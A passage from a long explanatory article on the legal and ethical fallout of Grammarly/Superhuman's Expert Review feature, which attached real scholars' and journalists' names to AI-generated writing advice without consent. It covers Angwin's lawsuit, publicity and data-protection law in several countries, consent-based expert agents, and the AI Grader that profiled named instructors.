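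A separate branch of the right concerns money. In 1999 the same court allowed Marlene Dietrich's daughter to claim damages for merchandise that used her mother's name and picture. In 2006 it limited such commercial claims to ten years after death.

A claim for Abulafia would fall well within that period. The case also has a link to Germany, because Krebs works in Bochum and may have seen Abulafia's name there. His heirs could ask a German court for the fee that Superhuman would have had to pay for a licence. They would first have to persuade the court to apply German law to an Englishman's name and an American company's software, and it is uncertain whether they could. A claim based on dignity would be harder to win, because the courts allow such claims only for serious attacks or distortions, and listing Abulafia as an expert on Mediterranean history is neither.

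### Why the Angwin lawsuit probably won't help

Julia Angwin sued on behalf of hundreds of other people, but her complaint, as filed on 11 March, is poorly suited to claims for scholars who have died. It relies on section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using the name of "any living person" for trade without written consent, and on section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which also protects the living. It makes no claim under New York's section 50-f or California's section 3344.1, which cover people who have died.

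The complaint also relies on California's common law, the rules judges have developed without a statute. For that claim, Angwin quotes the state supreme court's decision in *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979) on the value of a person's name. The family of Bela Lugosi, the actor who played Dracula, lost that case because the court held that the right to exploit his name and likeness was personal to him and did not pass to his heirs. The legislature created its post-mortem right five years later.

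In her last claim, for unjust enrichment, she demands that Superhuman give up money it should not have made. That claim does not depend on whether the person named is alive. But the proposed class consists of "all persons in the United States" whose names Expert Review used without consent. Abulafia lived and died in England, so he would have been outside the class even if Grammarly had used his name in the autumn of 2025, when he could still have sued.

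Angwin had no duty to represent him, and a narrower class is easier to defend in court. But her lawsuit would make companies pay only for using the names of living people. If she wins, a company planning another service like Expert Review would have a financial reason to use the names of dead scholars instead, especially those from countries like England.

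## Did using living people's names break the law?

Superhuman probably broke New York law when it sold advice there under Julia Angwin's name. New York forbids businesses to use a living person's name for trade without written consent, and Superhuman never asked for hers. It is less certain that she can also sue under California law, which would let her claim more money. No ruling on either question has been publicly reported.

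### What Angwin claims

Angwin lives in Manhattan and filed *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), No. 26 Civ. 2005, in the federal court there, the Southern District of New York. She makes two claims under the law of California, where Superhuman has its headquarters, and one under New York law. She also claims unjust enrichment in case those fail.

One of the California claims relies on common law and requires Angwin to prove that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. The other relies on section 3344 of the Civil Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly uses another's name" without consent on products, or to advertise or sell goods or services. For this claim, she also has to prove that Superhuman acted knowingly, and California courts expect a direct connection between the use of the name and the company's commercial purpose.

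Breaking section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law is a misdemeanor, and section 51 lets the person named sue for damages and a court order to stop the use. Angwin must show that Superhuman used her name in the state, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She does not have to show that the company acted knowingly, but if it did, a jury may add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish.

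To prove unjust enrichment, she must show that Superhuman made money at her expense and that letting it keep the money would be unfair. She believes the company earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review.

Angwin wants to represent a class of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, up to the date of judgment, with a subclass for New York residents. A court must first agree that the members' claims have enough in common. Angwin argues that they do, and that few of the experts would sue alone because each person's damages may be smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. If the court agrees, the experts will join automatically, as Angwin told her newsletter readers, but they could choose to leave.

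She asks for damages, the company's profits from the names, legal fees, and an order forbidding further violations. Expert Review is already offline, so the order would have little immediate effect, but it would limit what Superhuman could bring back. The Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, says in a subheading of *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* that "the stakes go far beyond one app".

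### The company's answer and the state of the case

Shishir Mehrotra told The Atlantic that the company thought the claims were "without merit" and would "strongly defend against them". According to TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature*, he said again in his Decoder interview that the claims were without merit, but admitted that Expert Review had been bad for experts and users, which does not by itself make it illegal.

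As of early December 2026, I found no public report of an answer from Superhuman, a motion to dismiss, an amended complaint, a ruling or a settlement. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the case page on the legal news service Law360, names John G. Koeltl as the judge and lists only one news story, about the filing in March. The court's records probably contain more, because defendants normally have to respond within a few weeks or months.

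Superhuman's defences are therefore mostly a matter of prediction, apart from the attribution argument that Mehrotra set out on the podcast.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most useful precedent is a dispute over AI voices in the same court. Lovo sells software that reads text aloud. According to two New York voice actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, people working for Lovo hired them anonymously through the freelance website Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Sage received $400 to record what the client called test scripts for radio advertisements, and Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the client promised to use only for research. The actors later heard a podcast with an AI narrator that sounded exactly like Lehrman. They discovered Lovo was offering subscribers clones of both their voices, under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

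In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken allowed the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 to continue, assuming for the moment that their account was true. Lovo had argued that because New York passed a law in 2021 about digital replicas of dead people, the legislature must have meant to leave replicas of the living unprotected. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a portrait, so the legislature had no need to cover the living again.

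He also allowed claims for breach of contract and for misleading Lovo's customers, who had paid for full commercial rights to voices that Lovo had no right to license. Sage could continue with a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording.

Most of the other claims failed. The actors had sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which bars businesses from misleading customers about who is connected with a product. Oetken reasoned that a trademark identifies where a product comes from, whereas the actors' voices were mainly the product itself. Their copyright claim over the clones also failed, because copyright covers a particular recording and not the sound of someone's voice. He dismissed their claims for fraud and unjust enrichment, and gave them a chance to rewrite their claim about Lovo's use of their recordings to train its AI.

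Before the lawsuit, Lovo told the actors that sales of the two voices were "negligible" and that it had removed them. The actors denied that the voices were gone. Mehrotra has likewise emphasised how few people used Expert Review and how quickly the company closed it. Facts like these may reduce what a company has to pay, but they did not stop the actors from suing.

Angwin's case is in one way simpler than the actors' case against Lovo, because Expert Review displayed her real name with a summary of her career. Lovo sold its clones under invented names and could argue that a clone was not the actor's voice. But names are harder to protect than voices in another way, because people can't discuss a journalist's work without naming her, whereas they can discuss an actor without cloning his voice. Superhuman therefore has more reason than Lovo to rely on free speech, a defence Lovo did not raise.

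Musicians are now testing whether the law protects traits less specific than a name or a voice. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that Isbell, an American songwriter, and several others have accused the AI music company Suno of exploiting their "identifying attributes". Angwin's case does not depend on that broader protection because it concerns the use of names.

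### Do the facts support her claims?

Angwin should have little trouble proving that Superhuman used her name without consent. Her complaint includes pictures of the comments, and the company has never said that it asked her. Its offer to remove people who emailed does not help the company, because New York requires written consent beforehand.

She also has to show that Superhuman used her name in New York. She alleges that thousands of people there had access to Expert Review, and Oetken accepted a similar allegation about Lovo's customers. At trial she would need better evidence, probably from the company's logs.

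Whether the use had a commercial purpose is more open to argument. New York courts define a trade use as one that would draw customers to the business. Superhuman could argue that nobody subscribed to Grammarly because of Angwin, since users saw her name only after opening the tool and submitting a draft. But Oetken accepted that using someone's voice to keep existing subscribers can also be a trade use. For as long as Grammarly gave free users a daily allowance, the named comments were also partly a free sample.

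California's Section 3344 covers names used "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", but for services it covers only names used to advertise or sell them. If the court treats Expert Review as a service, Angwin will have to show that her name helped to sell subscriptions, not just that it appeared in the feature. The people named on Grammarly's help page have stronger evidence of this, unless the company also used Angwin's name in its publicity.

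Angwin may also have trouble proving knowledge under section 3344. If an LLM chose the experts, Superhuman may claim that none of its employees knew she was among them. Mehrotra's inattention to the feature would not help the company much, because other employees' knowledge can count as the company's. Superhuman's employees built software to put real people's names on comments, and a court could reasonably find that sufficient. If the court required knowledge that Angwin's name in particular was being used, she could point to Newton's column, which mentioned her on 9 March, two days before Superhuman switched the feature off.

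Angwin says she was injured by losing control over her name, having it associated with work she didn't do, and not being paid. Courts usually accept that a company injures people by using something it should have paid for, even if the fee would have been small. Some members of the proposed class may have a weaker case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that people with misleading alerts in their credit files could not claim damages in federal court if the credit agency had never sent the files to anyone. Superhuman could make the same objection to an expert whose name appeared only when she looked for it herself, whereas Angwin's name had appeared to Newton.

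### Free speech

New York's courts exclude news and other matters of public interest from sections 50 and 51, and read this exception broadly. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger v. Omni Publications* (1990) to explain the law's purpose, but the plaintiffs lost that case. Omni magazine had illustrated an article about caffeine and fertility with a photograph of a couple and their six children, who had nothing to do with the research. New York's highest court allowed it because the picture had a real relationship to the subject and was not an advertisement in disguise. Superhuman could argue that Angwin's name has just as real a relationship to a draft about online privacy.

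Angwin has a better precedent in the case of Warren Spahn, a baseball pitcher. In 1967 the same court upheld an order against a children's biography of him that was full of invented conversations, although he could not have stopped an accurate one. Expert Review also attributed invented words to a real person. But in 2000 the court ruled against a teenage model whose photographs a magazine had printed beside a letter about a girl's sexual experiences. It did so even though readers could easily have thought the letter was hers, because the column dealt with a matter of public interest and the photographs were relevant to it. Superhuman would compare its comments to that column, but Angwin's comparison to Spahn's biography is better. The falsehood in the model's case came from placing real photographs beside someone else's letter, whereas Grammarly's software made up the advice itself.

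California courts also apply a separate test, based on whether the defendant transformed the person's likeness into something new. An artist failed it in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001) after selling T-shirts with his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The state supreme court accepted that the drawing took skill but found that its value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. Superhuman could accurately say that its software wrote new advice for every draft, but the software only displayed Angwin's name.

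### Incidental use and the disclaimer

Courts also excuse a passing mention that adds little to a product. Superhuman could describe Angwin as one of hundreds of names in one of several tools, seen by very few people. A similar argument failed for the telephone company Cingular. In a publication about its emergency services, Cingular mentioned that the test pilot Chuck Yeager had broken the sound barrier, then said it was breaking another kind of barrier. In 2009 a federal judge in California let Yeager's lawsuit continue, and a jury later awarded him $135,000, even though the statement about him was true and brief and Cingular had not claimed that he liked its phones.

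Names played a larger part in Expert Review. Without Angwin's name, "Sharpen the opening" would have been an ordinary Grammarly suggestion, so it is hard to call the use of her name incidental.

The disclaimer is unlikely to help Superhuman much in this lawsuit. A prominent one might have stopped customers from believing that Angwin endorsed Grammarly, but the publicity laws require her consent even if nobody is misled. The disclaimer might still persuade a jury that the company did not mean to deceive anyone, and so reduce any exemplary damages.

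A disclaimer would matter more under the Lanham Act, because Angwin would have to prove that customers were likely to be confused. She has not sued under that law, though she might have had a better claim under it than Lovo's actors did, since her name on a comment identifies her as the supposed source of the advice.

### Section 230 and the small print

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. If Expert Review relied on other companies' LLMs, Superhuman could try to argue that those companies provided the comments. But Superhuman's software requested the comments, and Superhuman displayed them in its own product.

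A recent case about professors suggests that the argument would fail. Academia, a website where scholars share papers, sells a service called Mentions that tells them who has cited their work. It advertised the service by emailing members that a professor with the surname Judge had mentioned them. *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (2026), a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, explains why a federal court in California let Judge's class action continue in May 2026. Academia said that it was only passing on information from Judge's own papers. The court answered that the company had turned this information into an advertisement and so was partly responsible for creating it. As far as anyone knows, Judge had cited the people who received the emails, whereas Angwin had not given the advice that Grammarly put under her name, so Superhuman has even less claim to have been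 passing on someone else's information.

Academia also tried to move the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. It said that Judge had viewed its site tens of thousands of times and opened thousands of emails with links to its terms of use. The court found no clear sign that he had agreed to the terms. After he sued, Academia changed the terms to require arbitration and to let it use members' names in advertising. The court voided the changes for members of the proposed class.

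Superhuman may try something similar with experts who use Grammarly. In *You waive your right to a class action*, a note on a website that reviews terms of service, the volunteer ThePainofTOS quotes a clause that lets users and Superhuman bring claims against each other "only on an individual basis". Many of the named experts write for a living, and some probably have accounts. The company would have to prove that they had accepted the clause and that it covers a dispute about their names, which has little to do with their own use of the program. It could not use the clause against experts who had never signed up.

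### Can a New Yorker rely on California law?

A federal court in New York uses New York's rules to decide which state's law applies to a claim like Angwin's, and those rules generally select the law of the state where the plaintiff lives. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the appeals court that reviews Koeltl's rulings applied Oregon law to a claim by the film star Ginger Rogers because she lived there. If Koeltl does the same, Angwin will have to rely on New York law, and both of her California claims will probably fail.

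Her lawyers seem to have expected this objection. The complaint states that Superhuman collected information about the experts in California, built the tool there and distributed it from there. It adds that Angwin often works in California as a reporter. These facts would help if the court asked where the wrong took place, but they don't change where she lives. Her lawyers could solve part of the problem by adding a second plaintiff who lives in California.

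The same rule is a problem for the nationwide class. Language Log quotes Angwin as saying that at least 25 states have similar publicity laws. Those laws differ in what claimants must prove and what they can recover, and the remaining states may offer less protection. Koeltl could decide that these differences outweigh what the experts have in common, and approve only the New York subclass. Angwin has called for a federal right of publicity, which would give all the experts the same claim.

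If New York law applies, she will probably lose the unjust enrichment claim as well. Oetken dismissed such a claim against Lovo because the Civil Rights Law replaces all common-law claims about the unauthorised use of a person's name or image. His decision does not bind Koeltl, but other judges in the district have taken the same view. Her claim under sections 50 and 51 would remain, and it is the strongest of the four.

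She brought that claim on time, since New York allows one year from first publication and she sued within seven months of the launch. Oetken also thought Lovo might have restarted the year each time its software produced a new clip. That reasoning would help experts whose names first appeared early on.

### How much could Superhuman have to pay?

Section 3344 entitles an injured person to $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater. She can also claim any profits from the use of her name that those damages don't already include, and the court may award punitive damages.

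If California law covered 500 named experts and each received the $750 minimum, the total would be $375,000. Angwin sued under a law that lets federal courts hear class actions worth more than $5 million, and it would take 6,667 experts at $750 each to reach that figure. With 500 experts, most of the $5 million would have to come from actual damages or profits.

Actual damages would probably be the fee each expert could have charged for a licence. An average of $10,000 would bring the total for 500 people to $5 million. At $1,200, the amount Lehrman received for his recordings, the total would be $600,000. Nobody knows the right figure, because there is no established market for putting a scholar's name on AI advice. Stephen King could presumably charge far more than a little-known historian, which would make damages harder to calculate for the whole class.

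The experts could instead accept the minimum and try to recover the remaining $4,625,000 from profits. That is roughly what Grammarly would collect from 32,000 yearly subscriptions at $144. Judging by its revenue, the company has many more subscribers than that, but they were also paying for other tools. If a court attributed one per cent of each subscription to the experts' names, reaching that sum would take about 3.2 million subscriptions, before the company deducted any expenses. California law makes this a little easier for the experts because they have to prove only the revenue that came from their names, while the company has to prove its expenses.

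The case can stay in federal court even if the award is much lower than $5 million, as long as Angwin made her original estimate in good faith. She also relies on a separate rule for disputes between residents of different states, which requires her own claim to exceed $75,000.

New York's law offers claimants less. It has no minimum award, does not provide for legal fees, and does not expressly let claimants recover profits. An expert who could charge only a small licence fee would have little to claim unless a jury added exemplary damages.

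The California claim is also risky for Angwin, because section 3344 makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. Princess Diana's trustees had to pay the Franklin Mint's fees under a similar rule, and Angwin could face the same demand if Koeltl decides that a New Yorker can't use California law.

### Scholars in Britain

Scholars outside the United States would have to bring their own claims. If a British scholar sued in New York, the court might again apply the law of her home country, which has no general right of publicity.

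Data protection law offers a cheaper first step than a lawsuit. People in the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally free of charge and within a month. A comment displayed under a living historian's name is arguably information about her, even though the advice is invented. Superhuman might therefore have to give the historian some of the records that Angwin hopes to obtain by suing.

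The law also requires organisations to have a lawful reason for using personal data and to keep it accurate. A historian could complain that Grammarly attributed opinions to her that she does not hold, object to further use of her name, and claim compensation for financial loss or distress. Superhuman would probably argue first that British law does not apply. The law can apply to a foreign company that uses people's data in connection with offering services in the UK, and Grammarly has many British customers. But the company could argue that this rule protects its customers' data, not the experts'.

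A British version of Angwin's class action would be difficult to bring on this basis. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim damages for more than four million iPhone users without evidence of what each had suffered.

A well-known scholar might do better by suing for passing off. The racing driver Eddie Irvine brought such a claim against the radio station Talk Radio after it altered a photograph of him so that the mobile phone in his hand appeared to be a radio with the station's name on it. He won, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal set his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. Steven Pinker could probably prove the commercial goodwill that the claim requires, but an academic known only to specialists might not be able to. The disclaimer would matter much more than in New York, because the claim depends on what customers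 believed.

Living writers can also use the right against false attribution that helped Alan Clark, but they would face the same doubt about whether a short comment counts as a literary work.

### Scholars in Germany

Germany has similar data protection rules and gives people more control over their names. Section 12 of the Civil Code lets people stop others from using their name without authority if doing so harms their legitimate interests. Courts distinguish such use from simply mentioning someone, and usually ask whether the public would wrongly connect the person with the product. Mehrotra's claim that Expert Review merely credited people would therefore be an important defence in Germany too.

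A scholar could avoid some of that argument by relying on the general right of personality, which German courts developed from the constitution. In the 1960s they applied it to a magazine that had printed an invented interview with Soraya Esfandiary-Bakhtiary, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. She received 15,000 marks, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award in 1973. Expert Review's comments were shorter and much less personal, but they also attributed words to people who had never said them.

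German law sometimes allows companies to use people's names commercially without permission. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by the music producer Dieter Bohlen and Prince Ernst August of Hanover over cigarette advertisements that joked about them. The advertisements commented on events in the news and did not suggest that either man recommended the cigarettes. Superhuman would struggle to rely on this precedent, because advice on how to open an essay is not a comment on anything the named scholar has done.

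A scholar who won could ask for a licence fee, but it might be modest. In August 2025 a court in Berlin ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of Manfred Lehmann's voice in two videos. Lehmann is the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German.

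## Could AI reviewers with real names be offered with consent?

A company could offer AI reviewers under real names if the people named agreed, and a few scholars and authors have already agreed to something similar. Superhuman said it wanted to do this after closing Expert Review, but by early December 2026 it had apparently not launched a service in which named scholars or journalists review drafts. Permission would solve only part of the problem, because an expert who licenses her name still hasn't read the student's essay.

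### What Mehrotra proposed

In his LinkedIn apology, which Bonifield reproduced, Mehrotra asked people to imagine "your professor sharpening your essay" or a thoughtful critic challenging their arguments. He told Times Higher Education the next day that the company was "working on a version" that would do more for users and experts.

In his Decoder interview, which The Verge released on 23 March, he described a model based on YouTube, where people choose to join, make what they like and share in the revenue. An expert would build an agent and offer it through Superhuman's online store, which already split revenue 70/30. He did not say who got the 70 per cent, but such stores usually give the seller the larger share.

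To build the agent, the expert would write a manual explaining how she edits. She would add "triggers", instructions for how the software should handle particular kinds of passages. Then she would review its suggestions and tell it which were bad. Mehrotra compared this to training a new employee.

This would still largely be persona prompting, but the expert would write the prompt. That would address a weakness Mehrotra admitted in Expert Review, which is that published work reveals little about how someone edits. For example, a medieval historian might tell the agent to ask how long after the events a chronicle was written whenever a student relies on one. An LLM could then usefully put the historian's own question to many students.

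Patel doubted that an LLM could reproduce his editing even with his help. Mehrotra conceded that people whose work depends on an individual style would probably not be the first to succeed. He expected teachers to do better, and gave the example of an agent that helps with the facts of a historical period. But checking facts is the part of a historian's work that least needs a particular historian's name.

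Famous people would also earn more. Mehrotra suggested that an expert needed only 1,000 customers paying $100 a year, which would bring in $100,000 a year, or $70,000 if Superhuman kept 30 per cent. A specialist in late medieval Ethiopia probably would not find that many customers, though Patel might.

Even Patel would have to compete with free AI imitations of himself. For TechRadar, Lance Ulanoff gave Google's Gemini a news story and asked what he, Patel and Stephen King would each say about it, and Gemini produced detailed comments for all three. Unless an authorised agent were noticeably better than that, customers would mainly be paying to know that Patel had agreed.

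### What Superhuman had launched by December 2026

In early October 2026, Expert Review was not among the eight agents Grammarly listed. The other seven original agents were still there, along with Humanizer, which makes AI-assisted writing sound more natural. Later that month, the program's home page, Grammarly's *Free AI Writing Assistance*, had no link to Expert Review either.

Superhuman's store also contains agents from other companies. In June 2026, Superhuman's *Find AI agents that trivialize tedious tasks* listed mostly tools for jobs like making slides, finding files and managing calendars. The one clear exception was Radical Candor, which Superhuman says uses a "bestselling framework" by Kim Scott, an American writer on management. Her method is to be kind to colleagues while telling them plainly what they are doing wrong.

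Superhuman's store page, *Radical Candor*, lists the agent's publisher as Radical Candor itself, the business built around Scott's method. Users can ask the agent how to handle a difficult conversation or have it rewrite an email that sounds too harsh. Of the agents in the store, it is the closest to Mehrotra's plan, and he may have had it in mind when he told Patel that a number of experts had already built agents. It avoids the worst fault of Expert Review because it offers help with a published method and does not present its comments as Scott's own. Users who doubt the advice can compare it with her book.

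Mehrotra told Patel that an expert could build such an agent "today", but the expert could not necessarily sell it. Superhuman told developers that anyone could start making and testing agents, but that only "a limited set of developers" could publish them in the store. Other developers had to apply to publish theirs.

In *Go 1.0*, a later post on Superhuman's blog, Noah Silverstein announced a tool that customers on paid plans could use to make their own agents without programming. Customers can share these agents with their team, according to Grammarly's *About Superhuman Go agents and connectors*. A newspaper could turn its editor's written guidance into an agent for its reporters, with the editor's agreement. A subscriber could probably also tell an agent to comment as Patel would, as people already do with chatbots.

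The company's latest big launch came on 19 November. Dotson (2026), in *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite*, reports more than 20 new partner agents. The examples all come from companies, and none carries a scholar's name. They include a legal research agent from Legora and an Assignment Coach for students from Blackboard, whose software many universities use to run their courses.

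The same launch included an assistant that learns from a user's past messages and drafts new ones in the same style. This is the simplest form of imitation with consent, because the user has asked for it and can correct the drafts before sending them. The people named in Expert Review could neither request the imitation nor correct the feedback before it was shown.

In June 2026, Superhuman agreed to buy GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text. The two companies said they wanted to build the internet's "authenticity layer", according to Nichols (2026), in *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*. Dina (2026), in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, found it ironic that a company that helps people write with AI was buying one known for detecting such writing.

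Authenticity here means a human wrote the text. A detector might have identified the comments under Angwin's name as AI-generated, but it could not have shown whether she had agreed to the use of her name. It would presumably also flag the comments of an authorised agent, and fail to flag a false quotation that someone typed by hand.

### Experts who agreed

John Kaag, who dismissed Grammarly's "inspired by" defence as garbage, has made a chatbot himself. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* and answers to questions for Rebind, a company that sells guided reading of classic books. At 150 words a minute, 30 hours of continuous speech would be 270,000 words, more than twice the length of *Walden*.

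Readers talk with the software as they read the book. Kaag told Times Higher Education that Rebind contracts its commentators and inserts their words verbatim, with attribution. The AI chooses which passage to use and could pick one that doesn't answer the reader's question, but it doesn't invent Kaag's opinions. Kaag calls the company "we", so he evidently has a stake in it, and his description is a favourable one.

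Rebind's method works because everyone is reading the same book. Kaag could predict many of the questions a reader of *Walden* would ask, but he couldn't record comments on an essay that a student hasn't written yet. A feedback service could use the method for general advice, such as a historian's recorded explanation of how to use a charter as evidence. The AI would then have to decide when the advice applied, and tell the student that it, not the historian, had made that decision.

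Daniel Dennett agreed to something riskier when he let Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues imitate him with a model, because it produced sentences he had never written. But the study was an academic experiment rather than a product, and its readers knew that most of the answers came from a machine, which reduced the risk to his reputation.

Dennett gave permission for the study, but he opposed AI systems that pass for human beings. In 2023 he argued in The Atlantic that companies should be forbidden to make these "counterfeit people". The two positions are compatible because the study was not meant to leave anyone believing that the model was Dennett. A company that wanted to sell writing advice in his name would have needed to ask him again, which has been impossible since he died in 2024.

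After Wes Fenlon of PC Gamer found his name in Expert Review, another AI company asked whether it could do the same thing with his name, according to Bonifield, who does not name the company or give its terms. Unlike Superhuman, the company asked first. But if it meant the same thing, it was asking him to approve comments that software would make up and he would never see.

Napster, once famous for music sharing, asks people to volunteer AI versions of themselves. Ulanoff tested its View AI service in late 2025 and found that users could build one and add it to the company's library of experts. He thought the result "mostly just weird", though he gave Napster credit for getting permission. Volunteers control the use of their own names, but volunteering doesn't show customers that they are experts.

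The important difference between these cases is what the expert agreed to. Kaag agreed to the use of particular recorded words. Dennett agreed to an experiment in which software would speak for him, under conditions that protected readers from being misled. An expert who joined Mehrotra's platform would agree to let software speak for her to paying customers for as long as the agent stayed in the store, which requires much more trust.

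### What permission would and wouldn't fix

Permission would answer Maureen Ryan's main complaint, because she could refuse and Grammarly would not be able to use her name. Written permission would also remove the basis for a claim like Angwin's under New York law. Permission would settle the question of payment too, provided the expert understood the terms and was free to turn them down.

Consent would not mean that the expert had seen the advice. If 1,000 subscribers each received five comments a week from one expert's agent, that would make 260,000 comments a year. Checking one a minute would take the expert more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work, so she could check only a small sample. Mehrotra's plan for experts to correct their agents is sensible, but most mistakes would reach customers before she found them.

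To check the comments, the expert would also need to see the passages they refer to, because advice such as "sharpen the opening" may be excellent for one essay and useless for another. Grammarly tells users that its agents store their text only temporarily, and many students would not want a well-known professor reading their unfinished work. The company would have to ask some users to share their drafts, and the expert would see only what they agreed to share.

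With a licence, readers might be even more likely to mistake the advice for the expert's own. Grammarly's disclaimer said the experts had no affiliation with the company, but licensed experts would have one. A student could reasonably think that Patel had approved the comment on her headline because he had approved the product. The label would have to say that AI wrote the comment from Patel's instructions and that he had not seen the draft. Letting users read the instruction behind each comment would also help, because they could then judge whether the software had followed it.

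Some experts want such a service. Mehrotra told The Verge that he had consulted YouTubers and a prominent author before designing the platform, and that they wanted to stay in touch with their audience after people put down the book. He said one creator had lost half of their Google traffic in a year. He named none of them and had an obvious reason to mention the enthusiastic ones, but a writer with falling sales would plausibly be interested.

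Those falling sales are also a reason to worry about how free the choice would be. Patel complained that he was supposed to invent a new business and accept a revenue split because AI companies had already taken his work and made it worthless. Mehrotra answered that nobody had to join, but added that people who had seen YouTube only as a threat "ended up not moving forward to the future". Writers who hear that may feel they can't refuse, particularly if chatbots will imitate them anyway.

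Academics could also come under pressure from their employers. A university that subscribed to such a platform might ask its lecturers to write agents for their courses. A lecturer hoping to have a one-year contract renewed might not feel able to refuse, though a professor with a permanent job could. There is no sign that any university has asked for this. To prevent such pressure, a university could promise that refusing would not affect anyone's job, and let lecturers take their agents down when they leave.

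YouTube offers a system for detecting AI likenesses, a protection that Mehrotra did not include in his plan. Patel said that YouTube invited him to preview it in response to The Verge's report on Expert Review. A similar service on Superhuman's platform could search for agents that use a scholar's name and notify her. She would not have to subscribe or, like Angwin, wait for a friend to send a screenshot.

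### How universities responded

Universities could have more influence over Grammarly than individual scholars do, because they pay for subscriptions and recommend the program to students. Few seem to have said anything publicly about Expert Review. Times Higher Education asked the University of Birmingham, where Vanessa Heggie teaches, for comment. The university's published guidance on using Grammarly did not mention the feature.

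Others kept expanding their use of the program. On 20 March, nine days after the shutdown, Chapman University in California offered the agents to all its students and staff in *Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community* (2026). The university promised help that would preserve each writer's "unique voice" and did not mention the controversy. Texas A&M University is offering a limited number of Grammarly licences until the end of January 2027 under a pilot scheme.

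Grammarly had already removed Expert Review, so a university that subscribes for help with grammar and citations had little reason to cancel over it, though keeping the subscription may look indifferent. Cancelling would also have taken the tool away from many students who write in a second language and depend on it, as Verena Krebs once did.

Universities could also take the milder step of turning off a particular agent while keeping the grammar checker. According to Grammarly's *AI Grader user guide*, administrators of business and education accounts can control which agents their users have. A university could also require Grammarly to promise in its next contract that no tool will use a living scholar's name without written permission. That would protect the university's own staff and, if enough universities insisted, probably staff elsewhere.

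University teaching staff had noticed the new tools before the scandal. Carleton College, for example, added a video about further features to Kieran Barker's review in February 2026. But staff worried mostly about students letting AI do their work, and about another agent that could use a real professor's name.

### The AI grader and the named instructor

When Grammarly launched its agents in August 2025, it advertised an AI grader that would use "publicly available instructor information" to predict a student's grade. Grammarly's *Predict your grade with AI Grader* promised feedback that reflected an instructor's "grading habits and preferences". In March 2026, Jill Walker Rettberg pointed out that a student could enter the instructor's name, the university and the course code, and suggested that academics try it on themselves.

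A University at Buffalo video for teaching staff shows how this worked. The presenter asked Grammarly for help with a 500-word essay about clowns in Shakespeare's tragedies, and it wrote the whole essay. The presenter then named Mara Huber, a colleague who specialises in experiential learning, as the instructor. The grader searched for public information about Huber and recommended adding examples of experiential learning. When the presenter refreshed the prediction, the grader recommended mentioning international collaboration, another of Huber's interests.

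Following this advice would probably have made the essay worse, as Barker had warned. The university worried more that the grader could work too well, and warned staff how precisely it could target an instructor's known interests.

Carleton College reported that the grader searched for course syllabuses, assignments and RateMyProfessors reviews, which students write anonymously. The college added that people might have put some of this material online without the instructor's consent. An angry student's review could therefore influence what the software told other students about a lecturer's marking.

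In some ways, this was less objectionable than Expert Review. The student supplied the name, already knew the instructor and could see that the grade was a guess. Grammarly also wasn't using Huber's reputation to attract customers. But she had not agreed to it and could not have known that a student had used her name. The advice could also affect her work, because she would have to mark essays that software had adjusted to please her.

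Grammarly seems to have dropped the option after Rettberg described it. By June 2026, Grammarly's user guide listed only a rubric or assignment details as information to provide, and described the grader as "not a 'replica' of your professor". By September, Grammarly had deleted the passage about grading habits from its product page and was asking there for information about the assignment instead of the instructor. It also removed the words about instructor information from the copy of its August 2025 announcement on its own website. It does not appear to have announced or explained the change.

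The rubric is a better basis for feedback than the instructor's name. A lecturer writes it to tell students how she will mark their work, so the software doesn't have to guess her standards from her research. She could also write instructions for an agent, much as Mehrotra proposed, for students who wanted help before handing in an essay. The advice would be based on what she had chosen to tell them, and they could ask her about it in class.
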